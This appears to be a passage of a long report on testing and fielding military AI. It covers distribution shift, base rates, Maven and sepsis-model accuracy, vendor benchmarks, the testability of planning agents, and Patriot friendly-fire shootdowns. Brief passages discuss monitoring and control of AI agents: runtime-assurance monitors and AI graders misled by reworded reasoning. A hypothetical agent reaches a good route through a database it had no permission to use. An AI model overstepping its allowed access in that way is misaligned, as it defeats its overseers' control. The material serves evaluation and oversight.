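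Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can take a system outside its operating envelope without any visible fault. For example, a detector trained over desert may be used over jungle, or the enemy may weld metal cages onto its tanks. With most machinery, engineers can infer performance between the conditions they tested. A truck that starts at −10°C and at 30°C will almost certainly start at 10°C. Engineers can't assume that a machine-learning model will be as predictable between tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers struggle to generalize from particular tests of AI.

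An Air Force experiment described in 2021 shows how large the effect can be. Engineers first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from an angled sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. When they switched to a sensor pointed almost straight down and looking for several missiles, the program was right only about 25% of the time, Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

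In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers, though people sometimes retell the case as one in which testers believed the program was 90% accurate. Simpson found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data. A model calculates its confidence from the same learned patterns as its answers, so when those patterns no longer fit, the confidence can be as wrong as the answer. An operator who trusted only high-confidence detections would have had little protection against the program's errors.

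The experiment is limited as evidence. Simpson did not say how many trials were run, and the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so readers cannot tell from this account which change caused the poor performance. The test did succeed in exposing the weakness while the program was still experimental.

### When targets are rare

A detector's alarms can be much less reliable in the field than in a test because targets are rarer there, even if the terrain, the camera and the targets stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real targets and falsely flags 5% of other objects. In a test with 1,000 objects, half of them targets, it finds 450 targets and raises 25 false alarms, so 95% of its alarms are right. In the field, perhaps 2% of objects are targets. Among 1,000 objects, it finds 18 of the 20 targets but falsely flags 49 of the other 980, so only 27% of its alarms are right.

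The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where s is the share of targets the detector finds, f is the share of other objects it falsely flags, and p is the share of all objects that are targets, known as the base rate. The table applies it to the same detector at four base rates.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
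|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

For 95% of its alarms to be correct when only 2% of objects are targets, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary object in 1,000, instead of one in 20. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 3,000 varied ordinary objects without a false alarm. A test set made up mostly of targets contains too few ordinary objects to do this.

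Software can have high overall accuracy without finding any targets. If 2% of objects are targets, software that never flags anything classifies 98% of objects correctly. A buyer therefore needs to know the share of targets the software finds and the share of other objects it falsely flags, and needs an estimate of how common targets will be.

The same arithmetic can favour a weak detector. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, discuss the argument that in a war at sea, an algorithm that can tell only that something is there may be good enough once commercial ships have had time to leave the area, because nearly everything left is hostile. The argument is sound if the area is clear of neutral and friendly ships. But a detector that cannot tell ships apart flags all of them, so the share of its alarms that are right equals the share of ships that are hostile.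 If one ship in five is neutral or friendly, one in five of its targets will be too. The safety of such a system would depend on how well someone had cleared the area, which no test of the algorithm can measure.

### A sepsis alarm outside its maker's tests

A case from medicine has much fuller data than any military one. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, makes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

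The test measured how often Epic's sepsis model gives a patient who has sepsis a higher risk score than a patient who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

At the alert threshold used in the study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 17% of stays without sepsis. Because only about 7% of stays involved sepsis, just 12% of the alerts were right. If half the patients had had sepsis, 66% of the alerts would have been right at the same two rates. But the rarity of sepsis cannot explain the fall to 0.63, because that measure does not depend on how common sepsis is. The fall probably occurred because the patients, the hospital's records or the definition of sepsis differed from those in Epic's own tests.

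Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A different alert threshold would not have raised the 0.63, because that figure is calculated across all possible thresholds. And if a hospital has to tune the model to its own patients, it cannot judge from the maker's score how well the model will work there.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model scored 0.87 when predictions from a patient's whole stay were counted, but 0.62 when only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, the model did little better than chance. This suggests that it was partly relying on signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. The model was fairly good at recognizing patients whom doctors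 were already treating, but doctors needed a warning before they suspected sepsis.

### Maven outside the desert

Maven's detectors learned mostly from footage of the Middle East and did worse elsewhere. Their success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to The Economist's review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

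The same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms failed in snow and could not pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they could not assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, Manson told The Wire China. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the algorithms. The scores began to recover, but Manson pointed out that this took time, and that an army most wants speed in the opening days of a war. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. An army can gather pictures of terrain in peacetime, but it may not see how the enemy disguises its vehicles until the fighting starts.

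The best-known figures come from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes it as finding that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Military Times. Manson's article opens with a 2020 exercise at an Army base in North Carolina, in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. That passage is reprinted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). An old tank on a home training ground is probably easier to identify than one hidden in a snowy treeline.

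The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the reports that repeat it omit how many images the testers used, what share of them contained targets and how often the software raised false alarms. Readers therefore cannot use it in the base-rate formula. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre examined, but this does not give the share of ordinary objects it falsely flagged. If each square kilometre also held one real target and Maven found every one, only one detection in 11 would be correct.

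The comparison with human analysts may also understate the software's value. Maven's developers argued that an algorithm can search areas far too large for people, who can then check what it finds. Suppose analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images. If they spot 84% of the tanks in those images, they would find about 8% of all the tanks, while software that examined every image and spotted 60% of the tanks would find far more. Whether the unit is better off depends on how long the analysts need to reject the false alarms.

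These figures also describe only the detection models. Maven Smart System, the platform that soldiers use, displays the models' output alongside many other sources of data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the platform can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous because people can check the labels. A detection score cannot show whether this is true. It also does not cover faults in the other data, such as the out-of-date target information that former officials blamed for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

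No newer accuracy figures have been made public since 2024. War on the Rocks reported in August 2026 that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap with human analysts has closed, widened or reversed, even though the military had by then used Maven in a major campaign against Iran. Computer vision has improved since 2024 and the program has collected much more data, so the 60% figure may be out of date. But Manson's more recent reporting suggests that the difficulty with new surroundings persists. After a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels, an algorithm could recognize a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but its accuracy at sea still fell short of what the military wanted. On boats with a single camera, spray on the lens could make it lose track of a ship.

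Evidence from Ukrainian industry is thinner. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works for large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. This is one developer's estimate, not a measurement, and it may not hold for other companies' systems. But his company makes such drones and has a commercial reason to praise them, so his admission carries some weight. Camouflage also shows why the range of conditions in which a weapon works can shrink. Unlike the weather, an enemy can learn what a detector misses and do more of it.

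### Readiness levels for AI

The Pentagon has long rated the readiness of new technology on a scale from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked in actual operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale is misleading when applied to AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One successful demonstration in the desert would earn that rating, even though the rating does not record the conditions of the test.

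They propose that an AI system should also have to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria:

- Alignment: the system's behaviour stays within commanders' intent, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test results across varied and hostile conditions support trusting it.
- Governance: someone is accountable for it, tracks its versions and monitors it after fielding.
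- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions of the mission.
- Human readiness: operators and commanders have the training and procedures to use it well.

Data readiness is the most valuable addition for the cases above. Browne and Bailey give the example of a drone's vision model trained only on summer images, which would rate low for winter operations. An assessor could have given the same warning about Maven before its use in Ukraine by looking through the training images, without any flight tests. This check takes days at most, so it suits a program with little time.

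When the need is urgent, the proposal would also allow a system to go into use with one criterion only partly met, provided that decision-makers know of the shortfall and take steps to limit the risk. The system could also carry a restriction, such as a ban on use in certain conditions. A written restriction of this kind defines an operating envelope, which may help a crew more than the rating itself.

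The framework is less help in deciding whether a system passes. Browne and Bailey set no numerical thresholds and score no real system. They say a language model that makes things up in 10% of trials would not be ready, but they do not say what rate would be acceptable or how to work it out for a given mission. They also ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable in context without separating missed targets from false alarms. The detector in the base-rate example falsely flags 5% of ordinary objects, and at that rate its alarms could be right 95% or 2% of the time.

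None of the five criteria requires comparing the unit's performance with and without the system, so a tool could meet them all and still leave its users slower than before. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that governance checks can turn into box-ticking, and they would prefer an independent team to do the assessments. The Pentagon would have to staff that team after cutting the offices that employ such people.

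### What a vendor's benchmark leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored by a common method. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors instead of owning the methods and equipment for independent tests, and calls this a "rent-a-bench" model. Even an honest and careful vendor can seldom determine whether a product is fit for a particular user, because fitness depends largely on the user's circumstances.

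The vendor does not know the user's base rate and often cannot access the user's data. Companies that make drones for the Pentagon preferred their own computer vision to Maven's algorithms, although Manson understood that they had trained it on far less data. A company's system might score well on its own collection of ship pictures even if that collection has few of the Chinese vessels that the Navy most needs to recognize.

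A benchmark also usually tests the model alone, while the buyer will use it with particular cameras, networks and screens, and with an operator who may be tired. Manson reports that fitting algorithms onto drones from several manufacturers was a serious obstacle. A benchmark score also typically counts every error equally. Mistaking an ambulance for a tank lowers the score by the same amount as mistaking a truck for a tank, though the error with the ambulance could be catastrophic.

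Vendors also have an interest in the result. They can choose which benchmark scores to publish, and if the questions are public, they can train a model to do well on them, deliberately or by accident. An independent tester would remove much of this bias but not the mismatch with the user's conditions, so even the Michigan researchers' figures for the sepsis model would not establish whether it is fit for use at a hospital with different patients.

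Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting products. A detector that misses half the tanks in clear daylight pictures is unlikely to do better in fog, and a buyer can reject it without a field trial. Benchmarks also help buyers compare two versions of the same product, though the version with the better average score may be worse at the task that matters to the unit.

To learn more, a unit has to test the product on its own material. It could take recordings from its own cameras and area, measure what share of known targets the software finds and what share of ordinary objects it falsely flags, and combine these rates with its own estimate of how common targets are. The test does not need a realistic mix of objects, which saves a lot of time when targets are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a unit that sampled at random would have to label about 15,000 objects to include 300 targets. The test results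 would apply only to the places, seasons and enemy tactics in the recordings, and a unit about to enter a new theatre may have no recordings at all.

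## What makes an AI system testable

A system is testable to the extent that tests done beforehand can show how it will behave in use. A system that nobody has tested poses a different problem from one that current methods cannot test well. If nobody has flown the drone software that marks armoured vehicles, a unit will learn much of what it needs to know from a few weeks of test flights. If testers spend the same weeks on an AI agent that plans supply convoys, their results may no longer apply once the agent has built up a memory and gained access to new databases. In that case, a better test method or a more limited use would help more than extra testing time.

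Testability also depends on what testers want to measure. They can easily measure how quickly the planning agent answers, but they will struggle to measure how good its plans are.

### What testers rely on

Nobody can try every input, so testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try a few from each, assuming the system will handle the rest of the group the same way. They add extra tests at the edges of the range, where ordinary software often fails. This works well for aircraft because engineers know from physics where to expect sudden changes, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense points out in its 2025 guidebook on testing AI that machine learning mostly lacks such a theory. Poor performance may occur in patches scattered throughout the range of conditions, so testers need more closely spaced test points.

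Testers also need a test oracle to tell right outputs from wrong ones. For a photograph of a vehicle, the oracle might be a label from someone who knows what the vehicle was. A convoy plan has no such label, because several plans may be good and experienced officers may disagree about which is best. If the buyer required the agent to be "as good as a human planner", they would still have to say whether that means the average planner or the best one, and whether the agent must match that planner on average or avoid their worst mistakes.

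Without an oracle, testers can sometimes use metamorphic testing, which checks how the output changes when the input changes. If they double the length of a route and change nothing else, the agent's fuel estimate should rise. If they replace a word in the order with a synonym, the plan should stay the same. These checks are easy to run and expose inconsistency, but an agent that always estimates half the fuel needed would pass both.

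When a system behaves repeatably, testers can treat each trial as another sample of the same behaviour. They can handle some randomness by running more trials, as long as its pattern stays the same. The sensitivity of AI models to small changes in input is a harder problem. Light and dust on a test range vary slightly between trials, so testers may be unable to reproduce a failure they saw earlier.

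An AI system is easier to test if testers can observe the steps that led to an output, because a system can pass a small number of tests by luck or for the wrong reason. A detector might identify tanks by the track marks around them, then fail when the ground is frozen and tanks leave no marks. Testers can check for this by blanking out parts of an image to see which parts change the answer. With an agent, they can read the record of which databases it consulted and in what order. Vendors may see such access as a threat to their trade secrets, so the Department of Defense wants test staff to advise on contracts before anyone signs them.

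A frozen configuration means that the system in the field is the one that was tested. Engineers who fit a truck with new tyres can work out which tests to repeat, but retraining a model may change its behaviour anywhere, and they generally cannot predict by how much.

Finally, testing is much faster if the behaviour of the parts predicts the behaviour of the whole, but with AI models it may not. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which an attacker combined two models that each seemed safe. The attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either model alone, but 43% of the time by using them together. The experiment shows that testing each part separately can miss a danger in the combination. Because it involved deliberate misuse, it does not indicate how often a military system would fail by accident.

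### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined how far these conditions hold for AI agents in command and control, the work of directing forces during an operation. The Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The researchers asked whether anyone could keep such a promise with current methods.

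Researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They identified eight assumptions in four groups, concluded that the properties of AI agents weaken all eight, and illustrated each with an invented military scenario.

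Three of the assumptions concern specifiability, or whether testers can describe a system well enough in advance to design tests for it. Testers assume that they can sort its behaviour into classes, that they know what inputs it will receive, and that they know which tools and databases it will use. In one scenario, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would classify both as unit reassignments and might test only the harmless one.

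Testers also make three assumptions about stability: that repeated trials sample the same process, that their evidence remains valid until someone declares a change, and that the system keeps the same objective. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on both what the sensors reported and what it inferred from earlier reports, without separating the two. Those stored inferences affect its later output, but they did not exist when testers examined it. Since nobody has installed a new version, no rule requires a new test. The navy could freeze the agent's memory, but then the agent could no longer carry new information from one watch to the next, which is part of why the navy bought it.

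Composability assumes that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, yet the three may be based on different positions for the same troops. Human staffs would often notice this while talking to one another, but here a coordinating agent has replaced those conversations. Testing the whole group at once could reveal such conflicts, but variation between runs can hide the effect that testers want to measure. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy of ten designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

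The remaining assumption is that the system is supervisable, meaning that a human operator can understand it and has the authority and time to stop it. In the example, an agent proposes new assignments whenever a unit's status changes, so the officer who approves them has the most proposals to check when the battle is busiest. A high approval rate cannot show whether this supervision works, because the rate rises both when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking.

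Richard and colleagues inferred the difficulties from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running experiments, so they can say where the usual reasoning is weak but not how often it would mislead a tester. Their only sources were public documents and about a dozen interviews. Classified programs may have solved some of these problems, and test-range staff may have useful methods they have never written down.

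A buyer can also choose to avoid some of the weaknesses. They can have an agent's memory cleared after each task, restrict the agent to a fixed list of databases, or forbid it to delegate work to other agents. Each restriction makes the agent easier to test but removes some of the abilities that made it attractive.

### Three systems and a month of testing

The same conditions can be used to compare three systems. The first is an image classifier that labels vehicles in photographs. The second is an attack drone whose pilot chooses the target and whose software steers the last few seconds in case jamming cuts the radio link. The third is the planning agent, which has a memory and access to tools.

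| What testers need | Image classifier | Drone that steers its last seconds | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded inputs | Fairly good: images from a known camera, though weather and camouflage vary | Fair: a few seconds of video, with varying wind, speed and target movement | Poor: whatever the agent retrieves |
| Test oracle | Good: labels from people who know what is in the picture | Good: the drone hits the chosen target or misses it | Poor: many acceptable plans |
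| Repeatable behaviour | Good for identical images | Fair: no two flights are quite the same | Poor: varies between runs and with memory |
| Observable steps | Limited | Fair: video and flight records show where it lost the target | Mixed: records show each action but not always its cause |
| Frozen configuration | Good until someone retrains the model | Good until someone updates the software | Poor: memory changes during use |
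| Parts that predict the whole | Good, if the classifier works alone | Fair: camera, tracking and steering affect one another | Poor, especially with several agents |

The classifier is the easiest to test, but a full month of testing would probably help most with the drone. If the unit already has varied, labelled photographs, it can learn most of what they can show about the classifier in a few days. Recordings are much less useful for the drone because its steering determines what its camera films next, so the unit has to fly it. At 20 flights a day against dummy targets, a month would give 600 results, each a clear hit or miss. If the flights were independent, they would establish the hit rate to within about four percentage points. Divided equally among six conditions, such as dusk or a moving target, they would establish each rate to within about ten points. The unit could then tell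 pilots which attacks are likely to fail.

A simulator could provide far more flights, but the results may not carry over to the real aircraft. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed an AI for aerial dogfights that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot, who could switch it off. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led the test pilots to turn off the AI and end the test. The attack drone has no pilot on board to switch off its AI, but its simulator may also be inaccurate.

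A month of testing the planning agent would expose frequent and obvious failures. Beyond that, the value of the results would depend on how closely the fielded agent resembled the tested one. The testers would do better to spend part of the month deciding what limits to place on the agent.

### How an assurance case narrows the claim

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Suppose a vendor claims that its agent plans supply convoys safely and offers 300 sound plans from a trial as evidence. Someone still has to explain why the agent will behave in the field as it did in the trial. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weak point in testing agents. An office can run every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same results in use.

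The vendor could make a narrower claim, that one version of the agent proposes usable routes for convoys of up to 20 trucks when its memory is cleared before each task and it has access to one road map and one fuel database. Even the same 300 plans would come much closer to supporting this claim, because testers can draw a varied sample of such tasks and the agent cannot change much between the trial and its use.

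Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims, covering specifiability, stability and composability. They propose none for supervisability, which would require trials with human operators. One of the ten gives the agent an operating envelope, much as makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, speeds and weather for their vehicles. Military planners would find such a list harder to write, because an enemy will look for conditions the list omits.

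A second claim is that testers can recognize a dangerous plan from the steps behind it, even when the final answer looks acceptable. For example, an agent might produce a good route after consulting a database it had no permission to use. Reading every record by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models as graders. On some software tasks, these graders have come close to human reliability. But in the first set of agent records with expert labels, no AI grader did well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning can also alter the verdict. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that AI graders suit exploration and triage better than certification.

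A claim that an AI system will follow a rule is probably easier to support when a separate program enforces the rule. A checker can block any order that lacks an officer's approval, or any route over a bridge too weak for the trucks, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Testers can examine the checker thoroughly if it is ordinary software with a few well-defined inputs. But it can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly, and "keep the main force protected" is too vague.

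A related design, runtime assurance, pairs a capable but unpredictable model with a simpler, more dependable system. A monitor switches to the simpler system whenever the model seems unreliable. The Department of Defense warns that this creates more work for testers, who must show that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works smoothly and that the backup can perform the task. Mathematical proof can sometimes replace part of this testing, but only for small models. One tool verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 artificial neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

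One of the narrower claims about stability is that when information is corrected, the system also updates everything that depends on it. A tester could tell the planning agent that a bridge is intact, let it make several plans, and then withdraw the report. If the agent deletes the report but keeps a summary listing the eastern route as open, it may still send trucks across the bridge. This test has a clear right answer, even though convoy planning as a whole does not.

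Most of these methods are new, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The narrower claims also restrict what the agent may do, so an officer who gives it a task outside those limits, such as a convoy of 60 trucks, is relying on it without evidence. Where evidence is unavailable, Richard and colleagues want officials to make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and state when the approval expires.

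### How test evidence goes out of date

Even a well-supported narrow claim applies only to the version tested. Suppose a vendor replaces its model every three months and a full trial takes two. A unit that adopts each model at once has complete test results for its current model during only one month in three. If it waits for each trial to finish, its model is always at least two months old, which is too old to meet the Pentagon's target of putting new models into use within 30 days of release.

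The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook that fixed test configurations "are a thing of the past". It therefore wants evaluators to reach conclusions that extend beyond the version they tested. Test results alone cannot support such conclusions, so the department recommends adding other evidence, including simulations, mathematical proofs, records of how the developer works, and the system's performance history.

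A system's performance history can help predict how its next version will perform when successive versions are similar. If eight updates have each changed a detector's success rate by less than two percentage points, the ninth is less likely to change it by much, though it still could. The history is a much weaker guide if the vendor replaces the detector with a new kind of model.

This approach requires more testers, and for longer. The department says programs will have to keep test teams and equipment they might otherwise have cut back after fielding. It published this advice in February 2025, three months before Hegseth's cuts to the operational test office.

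An agent's test results can go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing, because the agent's memory changes as people use it. To detect this, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests. Staff would regularly give both versions the same sample of real tasks. If the answers diverged, staff would know that the old results no longer described the agent in use. They would still have to find out which answers were better, since the agent may have learned something useful. This method overlaps with monitoring after release, but it only works if someone made the copy beforehand.

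### Whether automated testing can keep pace

People often reply that testing can become as fast as the updates. Commercial software teams often run thousands of automatic checks whenever a programmer changes the code, and a military unit could do the same with each new model. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has argued for continuous testing. He said at the Center for a New American Security that the services used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of tests. With AI, he expects updates within "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

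Shanahan also gave a reason not to freeze a system at the version that passed testing. He thought that without regular updates, especially during a war, an AI system would stop working as advertised and the enemy would find ways to corrupt it, which could leave a force worse off than if it had no AI. On this view, an army must weigh the risk of a new model that nobody has fully tested against the risk of an old one that the enemy has learned to defeat.

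Automated testing could work well for the image classifier. A unit with 3,000 varied, reliably labeled pictures of vehicles could run a new model on all of them overnight and would almost certainly notice if the detection rate had fallen from 90% to 85%. The labels and equipment remain useful when the model changes, so each later test costs much less than the first. The Department of Defense also recommends automated testing to cope with shortages of time, money and staff.

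To do this every month, the unit would need pictures that the vendor has never used for training. It would also have to keep adding new ones, since the old pictures cannot show how a model handles the enemy's latest camouflage. A vendor that sees the scores can tune its model to the test set, as with a public benchmark, so the government needs to hold some of the test material itself. Its contracts must also let it run the model on that material. In some systems, the government cannot test the model separately.

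The drone also needs a simulator, which is slow to prepare. A simulator approved for ordinary aircraft may be unsuitable for AI, because a model can react to image details that people and older software ignore. The department expects testers to check such simulators again before relying on them. A unit could run thousands of simulated attacks after each update and then fly fewer real ones, but the real flights would still limit how quickly it could approve a new version.

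The main obstacle to testing the planning agent is the lack of an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. A computer can check overnight whether 1,000 plans obey the fuel limits and avoid closed roads, but it cannot reliably tell whether the plans are good, and AI graders are not yet dependable enough to judge this. Faster computers would let testers generate more plans, but officers would still have to judge them.

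Automated tests also need people who can interpret the results and stop a release. Shanahan suggested training some members of ordinary units to test AI, perhaps giving them a patch like the one worn by Air Force Weapons School graduates, so that wartime updates would not always have to go back to a central test facility. This would bring testers closer to the conditions in which the AI is used. But they would serve under the commander who wants the update, so they would need a pass mark set in advance and the authority to enforce it. Shanahan said the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" for this kind of testing, and warned that it was risky to rush AI into the field for fear of losing to China.

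Wallin raised the opposite concern, that the Pentagon could slow itself down by testing every AI system the same way. He argued that an administrative personnel tool needs different tests from a weapon. Testers could then approve updates to the personnel tool based on automated checks and save scarce flight time for weapons such as drones.

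## What operators must be taught, and what teaching cannot do

A competent operator can get a system to do its task, can tell when its output is likely to be wrong, and knows what to do when it is. For example, a crew using the software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video should be able to set it up for the flight, should doubt its marks when the video shows a field of burnt-out vehicles, and should have another way to find out which tanks still run.

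Armed forces and companies use the word "training" for three kinds of instruction:

- Procedural training covers which buttons to press and in what order.
- AI literacy covers what is true of AI in general, such as that a language model can state falsehoods confidently.
- Failure knowledge covers where one particular system goes wrong and how often, such as that the drone software misses half of all tanks under camouflage nets.

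Operators need failure knowledge for calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. AI literacy may make them more careful, but they also need to know which outputs to check. Suppose the drone software raises 100 alerts, 10 of them false, and the crew has time to check 10. A crew that knows only that AI makes mistakes might check 10 at random and would find one false alert on average. If the crew has learned that the software does badly over ruined villages, it can check alerts from those areas first. If 20 alerts come from ruined villages and eight of those are false, checking 10 of the 20 would find four false alerts on average.

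### Why training depends on testing

Operators need to know when a system tends to fail. Instructors can teach them this only if someone has documented the system's failures, and most of that information comes from tests, especially operational ones. If the tests are skipped, the training course may be just as long, but instructors will have to fill much of it with procedures and general advice.

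Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, gives an older example in an essay for the Modern War Institute. The Army issued M16 rifles widely in Vietnam before it understood their flaws, with no cleaning kits and little training, and the rifles jammed in firefights. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human control over a military AI system likewise requires a robust understanding of its operating boundaries, which comes from development, testing and training. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that shorter deployment cycles also shorten training, so operators rehearse fewer scenarios.

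Instructors can still teach operators something about an untested system. Engineers can look through the training images and warn, for example, that none show snow. Users of similar systems can describe the failures they have seen. But this information seldom shows how often each failure occurs, so a crew given a dozen possible weaknesses still has to guess which to watch for most closely.

The more reliable a system is, the less instructors can learn from testing about its remaining failures. If the drone software fails on one flight in 20, 300 varied flights would produce about 15 failures, enough to show whether most of them happened in snow. If it fails on one flight in 300, the same test would produce about one failure, too few to reveal a pattern. Operators of a more reliable system also encounter failures less often, so they get less practice in dealing with them.

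### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its automation followed rules that programmers wrote, rather than rules learned from data.

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them, for example as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded skies, where mistakes are much more likely.

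When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war with unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and its crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. British investigators linked the incident to a failure of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly, according to The Register (2004).

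Commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and struck it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the order would lead to an automatic launch.

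Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. An Army board of inquiry criticized the training for relying on "rote drills". For 12 years, the Army had trained Patriot's control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

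A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, which is evidence that a rapidly fielded system lacks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings never reached the training courses or the crews' procedures. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested whether they could.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. The board identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Poor links between air defence systems could leave a battery almost alone. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the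 software, and this approach was poorly suited to the war.

That way of operating would have suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. Even if the software had misclassified only one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would have reported about 10 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. A spokesman for Patriot's maker, Raytheon, told SpaceNews that the board had confirmed the system performed as designed. That may be true, but it does not mean Patriot was fit for use in this war.

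Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, because the crew cannot supervise it. He did not mainly blame the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. Better training might well have prevented the second shootdown, since an officer who had practised with launchers on standby in automatic mode would have been more likely to foresee the order's effect. It is less clear that training would have saved the Tornado, because the crew had only seconds to act and the identification equipment had failed.

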